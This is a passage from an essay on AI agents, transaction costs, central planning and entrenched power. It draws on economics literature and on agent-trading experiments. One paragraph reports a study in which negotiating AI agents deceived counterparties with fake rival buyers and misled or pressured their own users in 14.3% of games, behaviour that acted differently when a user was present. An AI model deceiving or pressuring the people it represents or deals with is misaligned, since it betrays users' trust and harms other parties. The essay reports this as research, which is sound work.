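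Politics would still decide who starts with which rights. Krier would begin with the rights that courts have worked out over centuries and leave changes to democratic politics, which agents might improve by giving representatives a more detailed picture of what citizens want. The starting point could matter a great deal even if bargaining were free, because people often demand much more to give up a right than they would pay to acquire it. The essay leaves open whether an agent should correct this habit or respect it. Krier would also have the state continue to enforce contracts and protect people from threats that nobody should bargain over, such as engineered pandemics. Rulers who can break their own promises are a separate problem, which belongs with the entrenched-power view.

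### When talk is cheap for everyone

Economists have been more guarded about this prospect. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity*, agree that AI agents could greatly reduce the cost of learning prices, negotiating terms and checking that people keep to them. But they regard the overall effect on welfare as an open question, partly because anything an agent makes easier for one person becomes easier for everybody.

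Their example is job applications. An applicant gains by having an agent write a tailored letter to every employer in the city, but when all applicants do this, employers have too many letters to read and may make worse choices. *Congestion and signaling in the job market* (2025), a post on a blog about market design, cites data from a hiring-software company showing that the average opening received 242 applications in one quarter. The figure doesn't show how many of them AI wrote.

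A flood of letters also makes each one less informative. A reader commenting on the essay at its publisher, the Cosmos Institute, objected that some transaction costs are useful because overcoming them shows what people really want or can do. When an application letter no longer takes an evening to write, it is hardly any evidence that the applicant wants the job. The objection applies to politics too. A council can infer from a hundred handwritten complaints about a planned road that people mind. If agents can file complaints about every plan in the country, it will need another way to learn who minds and how much.

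Shahidi and colleagues expect platforms to respond by making it somewhat harder to participate again, for example by charging for each post on social media. Some job sites now give applicants a small number of signals to mark the openings they care about most. In *Reducing congestion in labor markets*, Horton and Vasserman (2024) found that even a restriction on applications that employers could lift by clicking a button reduced the number of applicants by 11 percent. It had no discernible effect on whether employers hired someone or how good the match was. This is good evidence that a market can have too many applications, but the study didn't test whether effort reveals sincerity.

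People would be glad to lose some other signals. A job-seeker may not dare to ask about maternity leave, because the question reveals something about them. If every applicant's agent asks every question the law permits, the employer learns nothing about an applicant from being asked. Shahidi and colleagues also point out that deferred acceptance, the procedure used to match young doctors with hospitals, requires people to rank their options. Hardly anyone could rank thousands of jobs, but an agent that had learned a person's tastes could do it for them, so the procedure might spread to markets that now rely on simple recommendations.

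How buyers and sellers would divide the gains is harder to predict. Price differences between shops largely persisted after the internet made comparison easy, though many economists had expected them to disappear. Sellers might respond to shopping agents by making their prices harder to compare.

### The same tools for neighbours and plotters

Several groups are trying to build this kind of technology or get others to build it. *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, from the research organisation Forethought, describes what it might look like. In automated negotiation, each party speaks openly to its own AI delegate, and the delegates negotiate through a neutral mediator that can receive confidential information without disclosing it. An AI arbitrator could settle disputes for a small fee, with human judges available for a larger one. Other systems could check compliance with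 a deal without exposing the parties' confidential records. Forethought concedes that parties would sometimes gain by misleading the mediator and that nobody can yet provide the security needed when the stakes are high. It suggests starting with low-stakes matters, such as the temperature of an office.

The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is putting £49.8 million into such tools, according to its *Scaling Trust call for proposals* (2026). Obadia (2026), setting out the programme's reasoning, states that AI is already "collapsing" the costs Coase described. ARIA plans to use many agents that each represent one person faithfully, rather than a single all-knowing system. It expects to open a test site in early 2027 where agents will run small organisations, trade with one another and sell real products.

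Forethought warns that price-fixers, crime rings and people planning a coup could use the same tools. To fix prices, firms have to find willing partners, agree on a price and detect cheating, all in secret. The public benefits from these transaction costs. Potential plotters also face a coordination trap, since each would join only if enough others did. A pledge that stays hidden until enough people have signed, like the one parents use to delay smartphones, would help them. Forethought still expects some versions of the technology to do more good than harm, partly because the rest of society could use it to organise against such groups. But it doesn't extend that judgement to coordination technology in general, and it isn't yet confident about which designs are best.

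### What agents did when they traded

Experiments in 2025 and 2026 tested how well language models bargain. The models often found worthwhile trades but missed some of the available gains. Stronger models tended to get better prices than weaker ones.

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) built a simulated market in which language models represented up to 100 customers and 300 businesses. A customer might want a particular dish from a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music, and a purchase had value only if it met every requirement. When the system showed each customer's agent the three best matches, the top models came close to the maximum possible benefit for customers. They did worse when they had to search for themselves, though the leading models still did better than buying from the cheapest restaurant that served the requested dishes.

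Increasing the number of search results from three to 100 reduced customers' benefit by 4.3 percent with GPT-4o and by 65.4 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. The agents also tended to accept the first offer they received, so a fast reply gave 10 to 30 times the advantage of a better offer. All these models are more than a year old, and newer ones may search better. The customers and their wishes were also artificial, so the experiment didn't test whether an agent can find out what a real person wants.

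Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) used real people and their belongings. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 employees for less than ten minutes each about what they might buy or sell. Each employee's agent then had $100 to spend and traded without further human involvement. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, including one that bought an employee a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. The employees then met to exchange the goods.

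Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once and told people only afterwards which one counted. In that one, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In two of the others, each person had a 50% chance of getting a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5. On average, an Opus seller got $2.68 more for the same item and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. A broken folding bike sold for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku. Instructions to bargain aggressively made no measurable difference. *The Automated but Risky Game*, a 2025 experiment in which agents haggled over 100 real products in simulated sales, also found that more powerful models could get better deals.

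People with the weaker model didn't notice. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair, participants rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku had got them. These results suggest that many users couldn't tell when an agent served them badly, which is a problem for Krier's view that competition will protect users because they will abandon such agents. A voucher for a basic agent might therefore leave poor people paying slightly more in every deal without finding out.

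Capable agents can also benefit the people they deal with. Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Agent*, had 243 people play a trading game in groups of three. Players placed different private values on chips of each colour, so a good swap helped both sides. They could ask an AI for recommendations in one game, get feedback on their own ideas in another, and let the AI act for them in a third. Only the last option significantly raised a group's total gains. Players who didn't hand over control still gained 21.6 percent more when others did, because the agents proposed better trades. Yet 44 percent of participants preferred asking for recommendations, and only 19 percent preferred letting the AI act for them. Players who received recommendations often changed or ignored them and went back to the trades people usually make.

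The bike differs from the chips because a higher price for it only moves money from buyer to seller. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, found a similar contrast in 11,200 simulated negotiations. They gave one side's agent a simulated user to consult, which raised that side's payout by an average of 13.7 percent. The increase ranged from 1.4 to 35.8 percent in three games about the price of a single item, but there was no significant increase in two games where both sides could gain by trading things they valued differently. The user's presence seems to have helped agents claim a larger share more than it helped them find deals that were better for both sides.

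It also made them less honest. The rate of misconduct towards the other side, such as threatening to turn to other buyers who didn't exist, roughly doubled. In 14.3 percent of games the agents misled or pressured their own user. This behaviour was unrelated to how well they did, so someone checking only the final price would have missed it.

A neutral intermediary may be better able to find gains for both sides. Yang and Nyarko (2026), in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, paired 344 people to negotiate the sale of a web address. In half of the experiment, a language model interviewed each side privately after they had agreed on a deal, then proposed a revision that would take effect only if both accepted. Both sides accepted in 65 of 75 pairs. The price stayed the same in 73 proposals, and the model added terms on matters such as the payment date and who would handle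 the transfer.

The timing explains why people might tell the intermediary things they had hidden from each other. A buyer with an urgent deadline hides it while the price is open, because the seller could charge more. Once the price is fixed, the buyer can reveal the deadline, and the seller can admit to wanting a quick sale too. But the method only adds to a deal already reached, so it doesn't help people who can't agree on a price. People who knew that a second round was coming might also hold back concessions in the first. Participants who had the intermediary were more satisfied, but Yang and Nyarko note that the extra attention may account for part of that, and they didn't measure what the added terms were worth.

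None of this guarantees that people will keep their promises. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents cross a board on which moving onto each square used up a coloured chip. Each agent held chips of mostly one colour and often needed the other's. The six models did poorly when one agent could finish alone and the other needed help. The agents did better together when they could first negotiate a contract that the game would enforce. In one version, the weaker agent could give the stronger one a reason to help by promising it a share of the winnings.

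An enforceable contract still requires everyone who matters to sign it. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) examines a proposal to give every worker an AI agent that bargains with employers over automation. In its model, a firm that replaces workers saves on wages, but those workers then spend less at all the other firms. Each firm bears only a small part of the loss it causes, so it automates whatever the others do, just as Bill keeps his cap whatever Rose does. The total harm is large, but the harm to any one firm is too small to justify a negotiation. Coase accepted that private bargaining fails when so many parties are involved. Even if negotiating cost nothing, firms would still automate, because each would do best by staying out of an agreement to hold back while its rivals signed it.

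## The view that no planner can know enough

An authority could order those firms to stop automating without their agreement. To give sensible orders, though, it would have to know which jobs were worth keeping at which firms, and what the workers and machines could do elsewhere. According to the dispersed-knowledge view, no planner can know enough about such things. Economists developed this view in a long argument over socialism, so most of the evidence concerns whole economies and large companies. That evidence is less relevant to a kidney exchange, which relies on blood-type and antibody tests that any hospital can run and report.

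The argument mixed three claims: that planning might take too much calculation, that people might be unable to pass on what they know to a planner, and that the knowledge might not exist until people compete with one another. A faster computer helps only with the calculation, so each claim needs its own answer.

### Too much to compute

The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises started the argument in *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920). He imagined a state that owns every mine, factory and machine but lets people trade their rations. If people swap one cigar for five cigarettes, the state learns something about what they want. It doesn't learn the cheapest way to produce it, because nobody buys or sells blast furnaces, so they have no price. His example was a new railway, which would make transport cheaper but use up iron, coal, labour and machinery. A private company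 can compare the savings and costs in money, but the state would have to guess from a list of tons and hours with no common unit. Mises accepted that the state could keep repeating the last set of market decisions if nothing in the economy ever changed, but real economies do change.

The Polish economist Oskar Lange replied in the 1930s that a planning board could find the missing prices by trial and error. The board would announce a price for steel and tell mill managers to produce as cheaply as possible, expanding output until the last ton cost as much to make as it sold for. If factories then asked for 120 tons and the mills offered 90, the board would raise the price. If steel piled up, the board would lower it. The board would never need to know how any particular mill worked. In an essay published in 1967, Lange asked "so what's the trouble?" and wrote that a computer could now solve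 all the equations of supply and demand in less than a second.

Suppose such a computer had to plan the output of steel and electricity. A unit of steel takes half a unit of electricity to make, and a unit of electricity takes a fifth of a unit of steel. People want 70 units of electricity and 40 of steel for their own use. Making just those amounts would leave too little, because the two industries also use each other's output. Adding what they need gives 90 and 54. But the extra output needs more inputs, which gives 97 and 58, then 99 and 59.4. The figures settle at 100 units of electricity and 60 of steel.

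With ten million products, the textbook method of eliminating one unknown at a time would take roughly 10²¹ steps, or about 30,000 years on a computer doing a billion steps a second. By coincidence, the Soviet economist Nikolai Fedorenko joked that computers would need 30,000 years to finish a full plan for the following year. But most products use only a few others directly. If each uses 100, one round of the adjustment in the steel example takes a billion multiplications, and the same computer could do 30 rounds in half a minute.

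Cockshott and Cottrell (1997), a computer scientist and an economist, argued that planning could balance an economy faster than a market does, and with less communication. They would draw up the plan in physical units and hours of labour, then adjust it in rounds until it balanced. Later work supports their confidence about the arithmetic. Fernández Salguero (2026), in *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning*, ran 90 rounds for an artificial economy of 2,600 sectors in less than a hundredth of a second.

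Mises had already pointed out that counting in hours ignores how scarce materials are. Suppose one table needs eight hours of joinery and two planks, another needs nine hours and one plank, and each plank takes an hour to cut. Both tables take ten hours, but if timber is scarce, the table with two planks uses up more of what other people need. The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich found a way to account for this scarcity. When a computer searches for the best plan within fixed limits, it can also calculate how much more the plan would achieve with one more plank or one more blast furnace, and that number works as a price, even for things nobody sells.

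So a computer could give the railway planner a common unit if someone supplied a full list of stocks, techniques and wants. Mises called rational planning impossible without private ownership, but his argument has not been formally proved. *A Formalization of Austrian Economics* (Komendarczyk, Block and colleagues, 2026) derived several of his basic propositions from explicit axioms but left the planner's problem for later work. Since the 1940s, the dispute has mostly been about whether anyone could supply the list the computer would need.

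### Too hard to pass on

The Austrian economist Friedrich Hayek argued that no planner could know enough. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) accepted that a panel of experts might be best placed to hold scientific knowledge, but he thought that many decisions depend on knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". A shipper, for example, earns a living by knowing which steamers are about to sail half empty. Someone else knows of an idle machine, or of spare stock that could fill a gap in supplies.

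Statistics leave out such knowledge because statisticians have to lump together things that differ in quality and location. A ministry might learn that a region's lorries run 60 percent full on average, but it can't act on that average. A dispatcher who knows that one lorry leaves at four o'clock with room for six crates can fill it. Hayek added that economic problems arise only because circumstances change. If they didn't, a planner could take years to collect the facts and then follow one plan.

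People on the spot still need to know something about the rest of the economy, and in Hayek's account they learn it from prices. If a tin mine closes, or someone finds a new use for tin, the price rises. Thousands of manufacturers then use less tin, and others produce more of its substitutes. Hardly any of them know what happened, and they don't need to. Krier's bargaining agents rely on the same idea, since they leave each decision with the people affected.

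The lorry is an easier case now than in 1945, because booking software can report its free space as soon as it changes. Knowledge that people can't put into words is harder to collect. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi called this tacit knowledge, and one of his examples was driving, a skill he thought no amount of theory could replace. Cars now drive themselves, having learned from recordings of traffic rather than from anyone's explanation.

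The Cosmos Institute's 2026 essay *AI won't fix central planning* concedes the point about driving but denies that it extends to business. A bank manager talking to a shopkeeper who wants more time to repay a loan may sense that something is wrong from his posture, the rhythm of his speech and how he behaved last year, even though she couldn't list these cues if asked. A planner could train a system on thousands of such meetings, but someone would have to decide what to record, and might keep the transcript and the repayment history while leaving out the handshake. The Cosmos Institute argues that the system would reflect this person's judgement and wouldn't detect when the chosen categories no longer fitted.

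That is a good objection to a system that reads a file someone else has put together, but a weaker one to a system that conducts the interview itself, chooses its own questions and learns from how the loans turn out. The Cosmos Institute considers this possibility and replies that the manager is attentive because her reputation and relationships are at risk. That may be right, but a bank needs to know which loans will be repaid, and the essay gives no evidence that only someone with a reputation to lose can predict that. People may also mislead a planner on purpose, however well it interviews them, and the theorems about private information address that problem.

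### Not yet in existence

The American economist Don Lavoie argued in his 1985 book *Rivalry and Central Planning* that Lange had answered the wrong question, because he treated costs and techniques as facts that managers already had. Lavoie held, and read Mises and Hayek as holding, that people discover the cheapest way to make something by competing with one another, so a planner who abolished that competition would have no such knowledge to collect, however good the computers and questionnaires.

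The Cosmos Institute gives the example of the Walkman, which Sony launched in 1979. Sony's market research had found no demand for a tape player that couldn't record, but Akio Morita, one of the company's founders, had noticed people carrying large stereos to the beach and went ahead anyway. Nobody could have looked up the demand beforehand, because people came to want a Walkman partly through seeing it. Even people with all the facts may miss an opportunity. The economist Israel Kirzner described a mother who pays a salesman five dollars for a toy that soothes her teething child, then finds that it is only marbles in a clear container. She had marbles in the kitchen and could have made the toy for less than a dollar.

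Davidson (2024) argues in *The economic institutions of artificial intelligence* that this limit applies to AI in general. AI can gather information, meaning facts that somebody already has. In Davidson's view, the knowledge that guides an economy arises only when people act in a market, and no system can work it out in advance.

The Walkman supports part of this view, since it is good evidence that surveys can miss a demand that a trial would reveal. But Morita ran a large company and overruled people below him, so the story doesn't show that those at the centre know least. A planner could also run trials, by opening a few shops or testing a rule in one town. It would have more trouble reproducing the market around Sony. Customers were free to ignore the Walkman, and if Morita had given in to his colleagues, another company could have tried the idea without Sony's permission. If a single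 planner turns down a good idea, nobody else may be able to try it, and the planner may never find out that it was good.

This limits planners who would replace a whole market much more than it limits those who would change one rule. A reader who commented on the Cosmos Institute's essay agreed with its argument but thought it set too high a standard, because planning could become ten times better without ever being complete. A city that wants to change its school hours has to find out how families would manage their mornings, but it doesn't have to foresee an invention like the Walkman. It can learn some of this by asking families and the rest by trying the new hours.

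### Who should own the cafés

If AI can pick up what people on the spot know, more decisions might move to the centre. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, worked out when that would be efficient. One of their examples is a café chain with a headquarters and two local managers. Each manager can put effort into learning what the neighbourhood likes, but no contract can specify that effort in advance. How hard managers try depends on how much of the gain they expect to keep, which depends on who owns the cafés. Managers who fall out with headquarters are left with nothing unless they own their cafés, in which case they can go on running them alone.

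The outcome depends on two numbers. The coordination multiplier, λ, is the factor by which a manager's effort becomes more valuable when headquarters directs both cafés together. Local autonomy, α, is the value of a manager's extra effort when running a café alone, divided by its value when running it with headquarters. If an extra hour of effort is worth $20 with headquarters and $4 without, α is 0.2.

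Brynjolfsson and Hitzig divide the proceeds by the Shapley value, a formula that imagines the parties joining the business in random order and pays each the average of what they add. They assume that the two managers can't do business together without headquarters. Three parties can arrive in six orders:

- In three of them, the manager arrives before headquarters and adds only what they can do alone.
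- In one, the manager joins headquarters before the other manager has arrived.
- In two, the manager arrives last, which is worth the same whoever owns the cafés.

Count the value of a manager's effort as 1 when manager and headquarters run one café together. Leaving out the orders in which the manager arrives last, a manager who owns the café gets 1/6 + α/2 of the return on extra effort. If headquarters owns both cafés, the manager gets λ/6, because headquarters brings both cafés to the partnership and the manager has nothing to run alone. The manager therefore tries harder under central ownership when

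λ > 1 + 3α.

With α at 0.2, central ownership is certainly better if coordination makes the manager's effort more than 1.6 times as valuable, since headquarters always has at least as much reason to invest when it owns the cafés. Central ownership can also be better below this threshold.

This assumes that headquarters can obtain what the managers know. If it can't, the model supports Hayek, because local ownership is always better. The second café is useless to headquarters without the manager who knows how to run it, so there is no gain from coordination, and managers who don't own their cafés still lose their fallback. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI lets headquarters obtain this knowledge by turning sales records, transcripts and the habits of skilled workers into data it can own and copy.

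Headquarters must also be able to handle the data. With N managers and a headquarters that can process only K of their cafés, central ownership is better if

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

For ten cafés and an α of 0.2, the expression in brackets is 1 + 0.2 × 11/9, or about 1.24. If headquarters can process only five of the ten, the threshold doubles, because the benefits of coordination at those five have to make up for the other five.

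| Cafés headquarters can process, out of ten | λ must exceed |
|---|---|
| 2 | 6.22 |
| 5 | 2.49 |
| 8 | 1.56 |
| 10 | 1.24 |

Better AI thus makes central control worthwhile even where coordination brings only modest gains. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig see early signs of this in retailing. In the 1980s Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough, bake and hand out free samples. Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central managers chose what each store would stock. The four largest firms' share of American retail sales has risen from less than 15 percent in the 1970s to over 40 percent. Many things besides computers could have caused that rise, and a large company doesn't have to make its decisions centrally, so the two company histories are more direct evidence.

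The model rules out deals between managers, though real café managers could form a cooperative. It also uses the same λ for every combination of cafés, which Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge is a strong assumption. More seriously for the debate about socialism, they treat local knowledge as something a manager has and headquarters could take over. This answers the claim that people can't pass on what they know, but it doesn't answer Lavoie's claim about knowledge that only competition creates, because the chain still has rivals and customers who can go elsewhere. The chain also buys its flour and ovens at market prices. Davidson argues that planning inside a company works only because outside markets supply such prices, and Mises had made much the same point about state-owned firms in a market economy.

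Brynjolfsson and Hitzig themselves note that machines may do badly in rare situations with little data, that a distant controller may react too slowly, and that people may insist on a human judge or pilot. They expect such cases to make up a shrinking part of the economy.

In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a reply to the paper, the economist Avi Goldfarb doubts that AI will only centralize decisions. He points out that a franchise often keeps its hardest-to-copy knowledge, in marketing and supply chains, at headquarters, while a manual already sets out many of the local decisions. AI could give the owner of a single restaurant the forecasting and stock control that once needed a large company. Online platforms such as Shopify already provide small sellers with payments and logistics without owning their businesses. This depends on wide access to AI, which Goldfarb thinks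 likely if several developers keep competing. He also doubts that a model of a firm can support conclusions about Hayek and socialism.

His argument can be expressed in the model as a rise in α, which is higher for a manager who can do more alone. Suppose AI lets headquarters process all ten cafés instead of five, but also raises α from 0.2 to 0.8. The threshold then falls from 2.49 to 1.98, whereas it would have fallen to 1.24 if α had stayed at 0.2. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge that knowledge could flow outwards, but expect central control to prevail where the parts of a business depend heavily on one another. Which effect is larger will probably vary by industry, and neither side has measured it.

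Brynjolfsson and Hitzig warn that centralisation would give a few very large firms more money and more reason to lobby. If the same firms ran the systems people use to search for and summarise information, they would also influence public debate. And people who expected machines to make the decisions might invest less in their own education, which could weaken democracy over time. In a 2023 article for Project Syndicate, the economist Daron Acemoglu argued that concentrated power would be dangerous even if the planner had perfect information. Stalin's government, he wrote, knew enough about Ukraine's harvests in the early 1930s and used that knowledge to seize as much grain as it could, and about five million people starved.

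### A planner that beat a market

In June 2026 Fernández Salguero published a computer simulation that directly compared a planner with a market. Each simulated economy had 150 sectors that needed one another's products, as steel and electricity do. The planner received an estimate of what people wanted, with an average error of about 3 percent, and calculated how much each sector should make. In the market, 140 firms adjusted their output and prices over ten rounds. An improved version of the market had smoother prices and more hedging, which the program modelled as extra supply equal to 22 percent of demand instead of 10 percent. A separate program then scored each system on 11 kinds of failure, including unmet needs, inequality, corruption and pollution, with a lower score being better.

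| Average loss | Planner | Market | Improved market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten original economies | 0.102 | 0.307 | 0.268 |
| Five held-out economies | 0.110 | 0.313 | 0.270 |

The planner won in every one of these economies, under all 25 ways of weighting the failures. In a simulated fuel crisis, it left about 8 percent of essential demand unmet, compared with 78 percent for the market and 67 percent for the improved market. Fernández Salguero also used a search program to look for conditions in which the planner would lose. The program found none, but it tried only 18 steps for each type of economy.

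Fernández Salguero nevertheless warns against treating the result as evidence for planning, because the set-up favoured the planner in several ways. The program scattered 140 firms at random over 150 sectors, which left 61 sectors in a typical economy with no firm. Firms could not move into the empty sectors, although a real shortage would attract them. The planner used the table of which sectors supply which, while the firms neither used it nor bought any inputs. The planner also followed a rule that put essential goods first, which the scoring rewarded, and the market had no equivalent such as emergency reserves. Finally, the program fixed the planner's violations of people's rights at zero, so the planner could not do badly on that measure.

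The held-out economies were hardly a new test, since four of the five came from the same families as the original ones. The planner also won in all 100 additional economies, but this didn't strengthen the evidence, because each one gave it the same built-in advantages.

The simulation also left out most of what Hayek and Lavoie were arguing about. The program gave the planner an average of each region's local information, which Hayek thought a planner couldn't get. Nobody in the simulation could invent a product or find a cheaper way to make one. Fernández Salguero proposes a test in which both systems have the same technology and pay for their information, and both planner and firms can innovate. That test would probably produce fewer one-sided results. For now, the result mainly supports the narrower point that arithmetic is no longer the obstacle.

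### Forecasts that change what happens

Even a planner with complete records would know only how people behaved under the old arrangement. Suppose a tax office finds that people who claim less than $500 in expenses almost never cheat, and stops checking them. Once people find out, many will claim $499. The pattern in the records was real, but it depended on the checks.

In 1976 the American economist Robert Lucas criticised the models that governments used to choose their policies. His argument, known as the Lucas critique, is that a model fitted to behaviour under one policy can't be trusted to predict behaviour under another, because people's plans depend on what they expect the policy to be. For example, past figures seemed to show that unemployment fell when prices rose faster. But if a government deliberately let prices rise faster to create jobs, workers would come to expect it and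 ask for higher wages, and the extra jobs would disappear.

Computer scientists study a related problem called performative prediction, in which a prediction changes what it predicts once people act on it. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an election forecast that alters turnout by motivating supporters of the candidate predicted to lose.

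A forecaster can sometimes allow for people's reactions to a forecast. Suppose a bridge has a 30-minute delay when nobody publishes a forecast, and each minute of forecast delay cuts the real delay by half a minute because some drivers go another way. A forecast of 30 minutes then produces a delay of 15, a forecast of 15 produces 22.5, and a forecast of 22.5 produces 18.75. If the forecaster keeps predicting the most recent delay, the forecasts approach 20 minutes, which is correct even though drivers react to it.

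If drivers react three times as strongly, the same method fails. A forecast of 10 minutes produces a delay of 15, a forecast of 15 produces 7.5, and the next three delays are 18.75, about 2 and about 27. A forecast of 12 minutes would still be correct, because drivers' reactions to it would cut the delay from 30 minutes to 12. Herbert Simon, an American economist and pioneer of AI, showed in 1954 that a pollster can in principle publish a correct election forecast even when voters respond to it, as long as small changes in the forecast don't cause sudden jumps in the vote.

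To find the 12, the forecaster has to know how strongly drivers react to its forecasts, and it can't learn that from traffic records made before the first one. It could publish forecasts and observe the reaction, or try them on a few drivers first, but the reaction may change as drivers gain experience. Zheng and colleagues' simulated tax planner could adapt to taxpayers who shifted income between years, because the simulation allowed such shifts, but it couldn't prepare for a tax dodge that the programmers hadn't thought of.

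Trivedi and colleagues describe such responses as "uncertain in detail but predictable in kind". A planner may not know how people, institutions and other AI systems will adapt to a new rule, but it can expect them to look for whatever the rule rewards. Trivedi and colleagues also argue that a more capable system could make matters worse, because exploiting an old pattern harder gives others more reason to change their behaviour. This criticism applies to systems that learn from a fixed record of the past. The extreme case in their argument is an AI that can predict everything except how the world will respond to it. A planner that had studied those responses would be in a better position.

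Sometimes more than one forecast would be correct. In the file format example, a forecast that the new format will take over comes true if everyone believes it, and so does a forecast that it will fail. Even a planner that knew exactly how people react couldn't determine from that alone which of the two to publish. If people trusted the planner, it would be choosing the outcome for them, even if it could only give advice.

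## The view that bad arrangements serve those in power

A planner's forecasts would make little difference to a ruler who already knows that an arrangement is bad for the country and profits from it anyway. The entrenched-power view describes such cases, but it leaves unclear why the ruler wouldn't prefer a better arrangement, which would produce more to share out. A dictator who takes half the income of a poor country would get twice as much by taking a tenth if the country were ten times as rich.

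Acemoglu (2002), in *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?*, calls the claim that societies will make such deals the "political Coase theorem". The theorem extends Coase's argument about the workshop and its neighbour to politics. If bargaining were free, a society would choose the policies that produced the most, and the distribution of power would affect only who got how much. Acemoglu argues that the theorem fails because nobody can make the powerful keep their side of a deal.

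### Efficient, mistaken or self-serving

Acemoglu sorts explanations of countries' institutions into three kinds. One is the political Coase theorem, according to which institutions that look bad are efficient given local conditions. For example, some North American Indians had no private hunting grounds before the eighteenth century. Without a market for furs, they had little reason to overhunt, so guarding boundaries would not have been worth the effort. Once they began selling furs, overhunting became a danger and they introduced private rights. A defender of the theorem could argue that Indonesia's heavy-handed government suited Indonesia just as free markets suited Hong Kong.

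Another explanation is that leaders mean well but hold mistaken beliefs. Perhaps North Korea's leaders chose state ownership because they expected it to make people richer, and South Korea's leaders guessed better. The third explanation, which Acemoglu favours, is conflict. People in power choose what benefits them, knowing that everyone else will lose more than they themselves gain.

A planner's advice helps only where an arrangement rests on mistaken beliefs. It can't improve an institution that is already efficient, and leaders who are serving themselves already know what they are doing. But an arrangement that begins as a mistake can come to serve a powerful group. A government may impose a tariff in the honest belief that it will help the country, and the protected firms may then grow rich enough to defend it after everyone has seen the mistake, so good advice would have to come early.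 A powerful group may also persuade voters that its favourite policy helps them, and then a planner could do some good by advising the voters.

### Two Koreas and 64 colonies

To tell these explanations apart, Acemoglu looked for similar places that ended up with different institutions for reasons unrelated to their economic prospects. One example is Korea, which the United States and the Soviet Union divided in 1945. The two halves had the same language and culture, and the North started with almost four times the South's output in heavy industry.

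| Income per person, in 1990 dollars | North Korea | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 770 | 770 |
| Shortly before the Soviet collapse | 2,841 | 8,704 |
| Late 1990s | 1,183 | 12,152 |

Mistaken beliefs could explain the choices of the 1940s, but Acemoglu argues that by the 1980s or 1990s North Korea's leaders could see that their policies had failed. In his view, they kept those policies through a famine because changing them would have threatened their own position. This is a reasonable inference about their motives. But South Korea's rulers were also dictators in the early decades, and Acemoglu leaves open why they avoided the most predatory policies. The comparison shows how much damage a self-serving government can do, but it doesn't explain why some dictators do less.

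The other evidence comes from European colonies. In a 2001 article with Simon Johnson and James Robinson, Acemoglu argued that Europeans protected property and limited government where they settled in large numbers, because they would live under those institutions themselves. Where disease kept them away, they built institutions to extract wealth from the local population. Disease killed about 9 of every thousand Europeans each year in New Zealand, 49 in India, 130 in Jamaica and 500 in West Africa. Local people had far more immunity, and Indian soldiers in Bengal and Madras died at about the same rate as British soldiers in Britain. The three economists concluded that settlers' death rates affect incomes today mainly through the institutions Europeans built. They estimated that institutions as good as Chile's could eventually raise Nigeria's income as much as sevenfold.

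Differences in belief don't explain this pattern well, because people with similar beliefs behaved differently in different places. English Puritans founded Massachusetts Bay in 1630, and historians often cite its institutions as a model. At about the same time, another group of Puritans settled Providence Island in the Caribbean, where they immediately adopted slavery and made most of their money by raiding Spanish ships.

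The death rates themselves are much shakier. Albouy (2012), in *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development*, a comment with the same title as the original article, points out that only 28 of the 64 countries have a rate from within their own borders. Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson gave the other 36 a rate from somewhere they thought had similar diseases. For example, they gave Angola and Uganda a rate from French campaigns in western Mali. Mali's own rate is 2,940 deaths a year for every thousand people. It exceeds a thousand because they took a yellow fever epidemic that killed 49 percent of an expedition in two months and multiplied that share by six. For 16 Latin American countries, the three economists started from the deaths of 19 bishops and multiplied the rates by 4.25 to match French soldiers fighting in Mexico.

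Soldiers on campaign also die of disease much more often than soldiers in barracks, and the data use campaign rates more often for countries that are now poor. When Albouy removed the borrowed rates and adjusted for the type of source, the link between settler deaths and insecure property almost disappeared.

Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson (2011), in *Hither Thou Shalt Come, But No Further*, agreed that a few extreme mortality rates might distort the result, but found that limiting their influence made it stronger, if anything. In the 2012 version of the reply, Acemoglu and colleagues objected that Albouy wanted to drop almost 60 percent of the sample even though historians know a good deal about European deaths in those places. The dispute was still going when the three won the 2024 economics prize. *Controversy over recently honored claims in the paper* (2024), a post on a statistics blog,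 reports one researcher's view that the data also fit other theories, which doesn't make the prizewinners' theory wrong.

The sevenfold figure for Nigeria deserves little confidence because it depends on the disputed death rates. The cases of the Puritans and the two Koreas don't depend on those rates, and they are good evidence that people will keep up an arrangement that ruins others. But they can't show how much of the world's poverty this behavior explains.

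### Two promises nobody can enforce

The puzzle about the dictator remains, because a ruler and the citizens could both gain from a deal. Suppose a country's citizens can produce 100 a year by working openly. If they expect the ruler to take more than 20, they prefer to farm where the ruler can't see or tax them. At present they expect to lose everything, so they hide and the ruler gets nothing. Both sides would be better off with a tax of 15.

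Acemoglu argues that they may not agree on it because of a double commitment problem, in which either side could later break its promise and nobody could stop it. The ruler can promise to take only 15, but once the harvest is in, the ruler can take all 100, and the ruler controls the courts that would punish anyone else for breaking a contract. Alternatively, the citizens can promise to pay the ruler 15 a year to step down, but a ruler who has stepped down can no longer make them pay. Each side can see that the other would have a reason to cheat, so the ruler stays in power and the citizens stay hidden.

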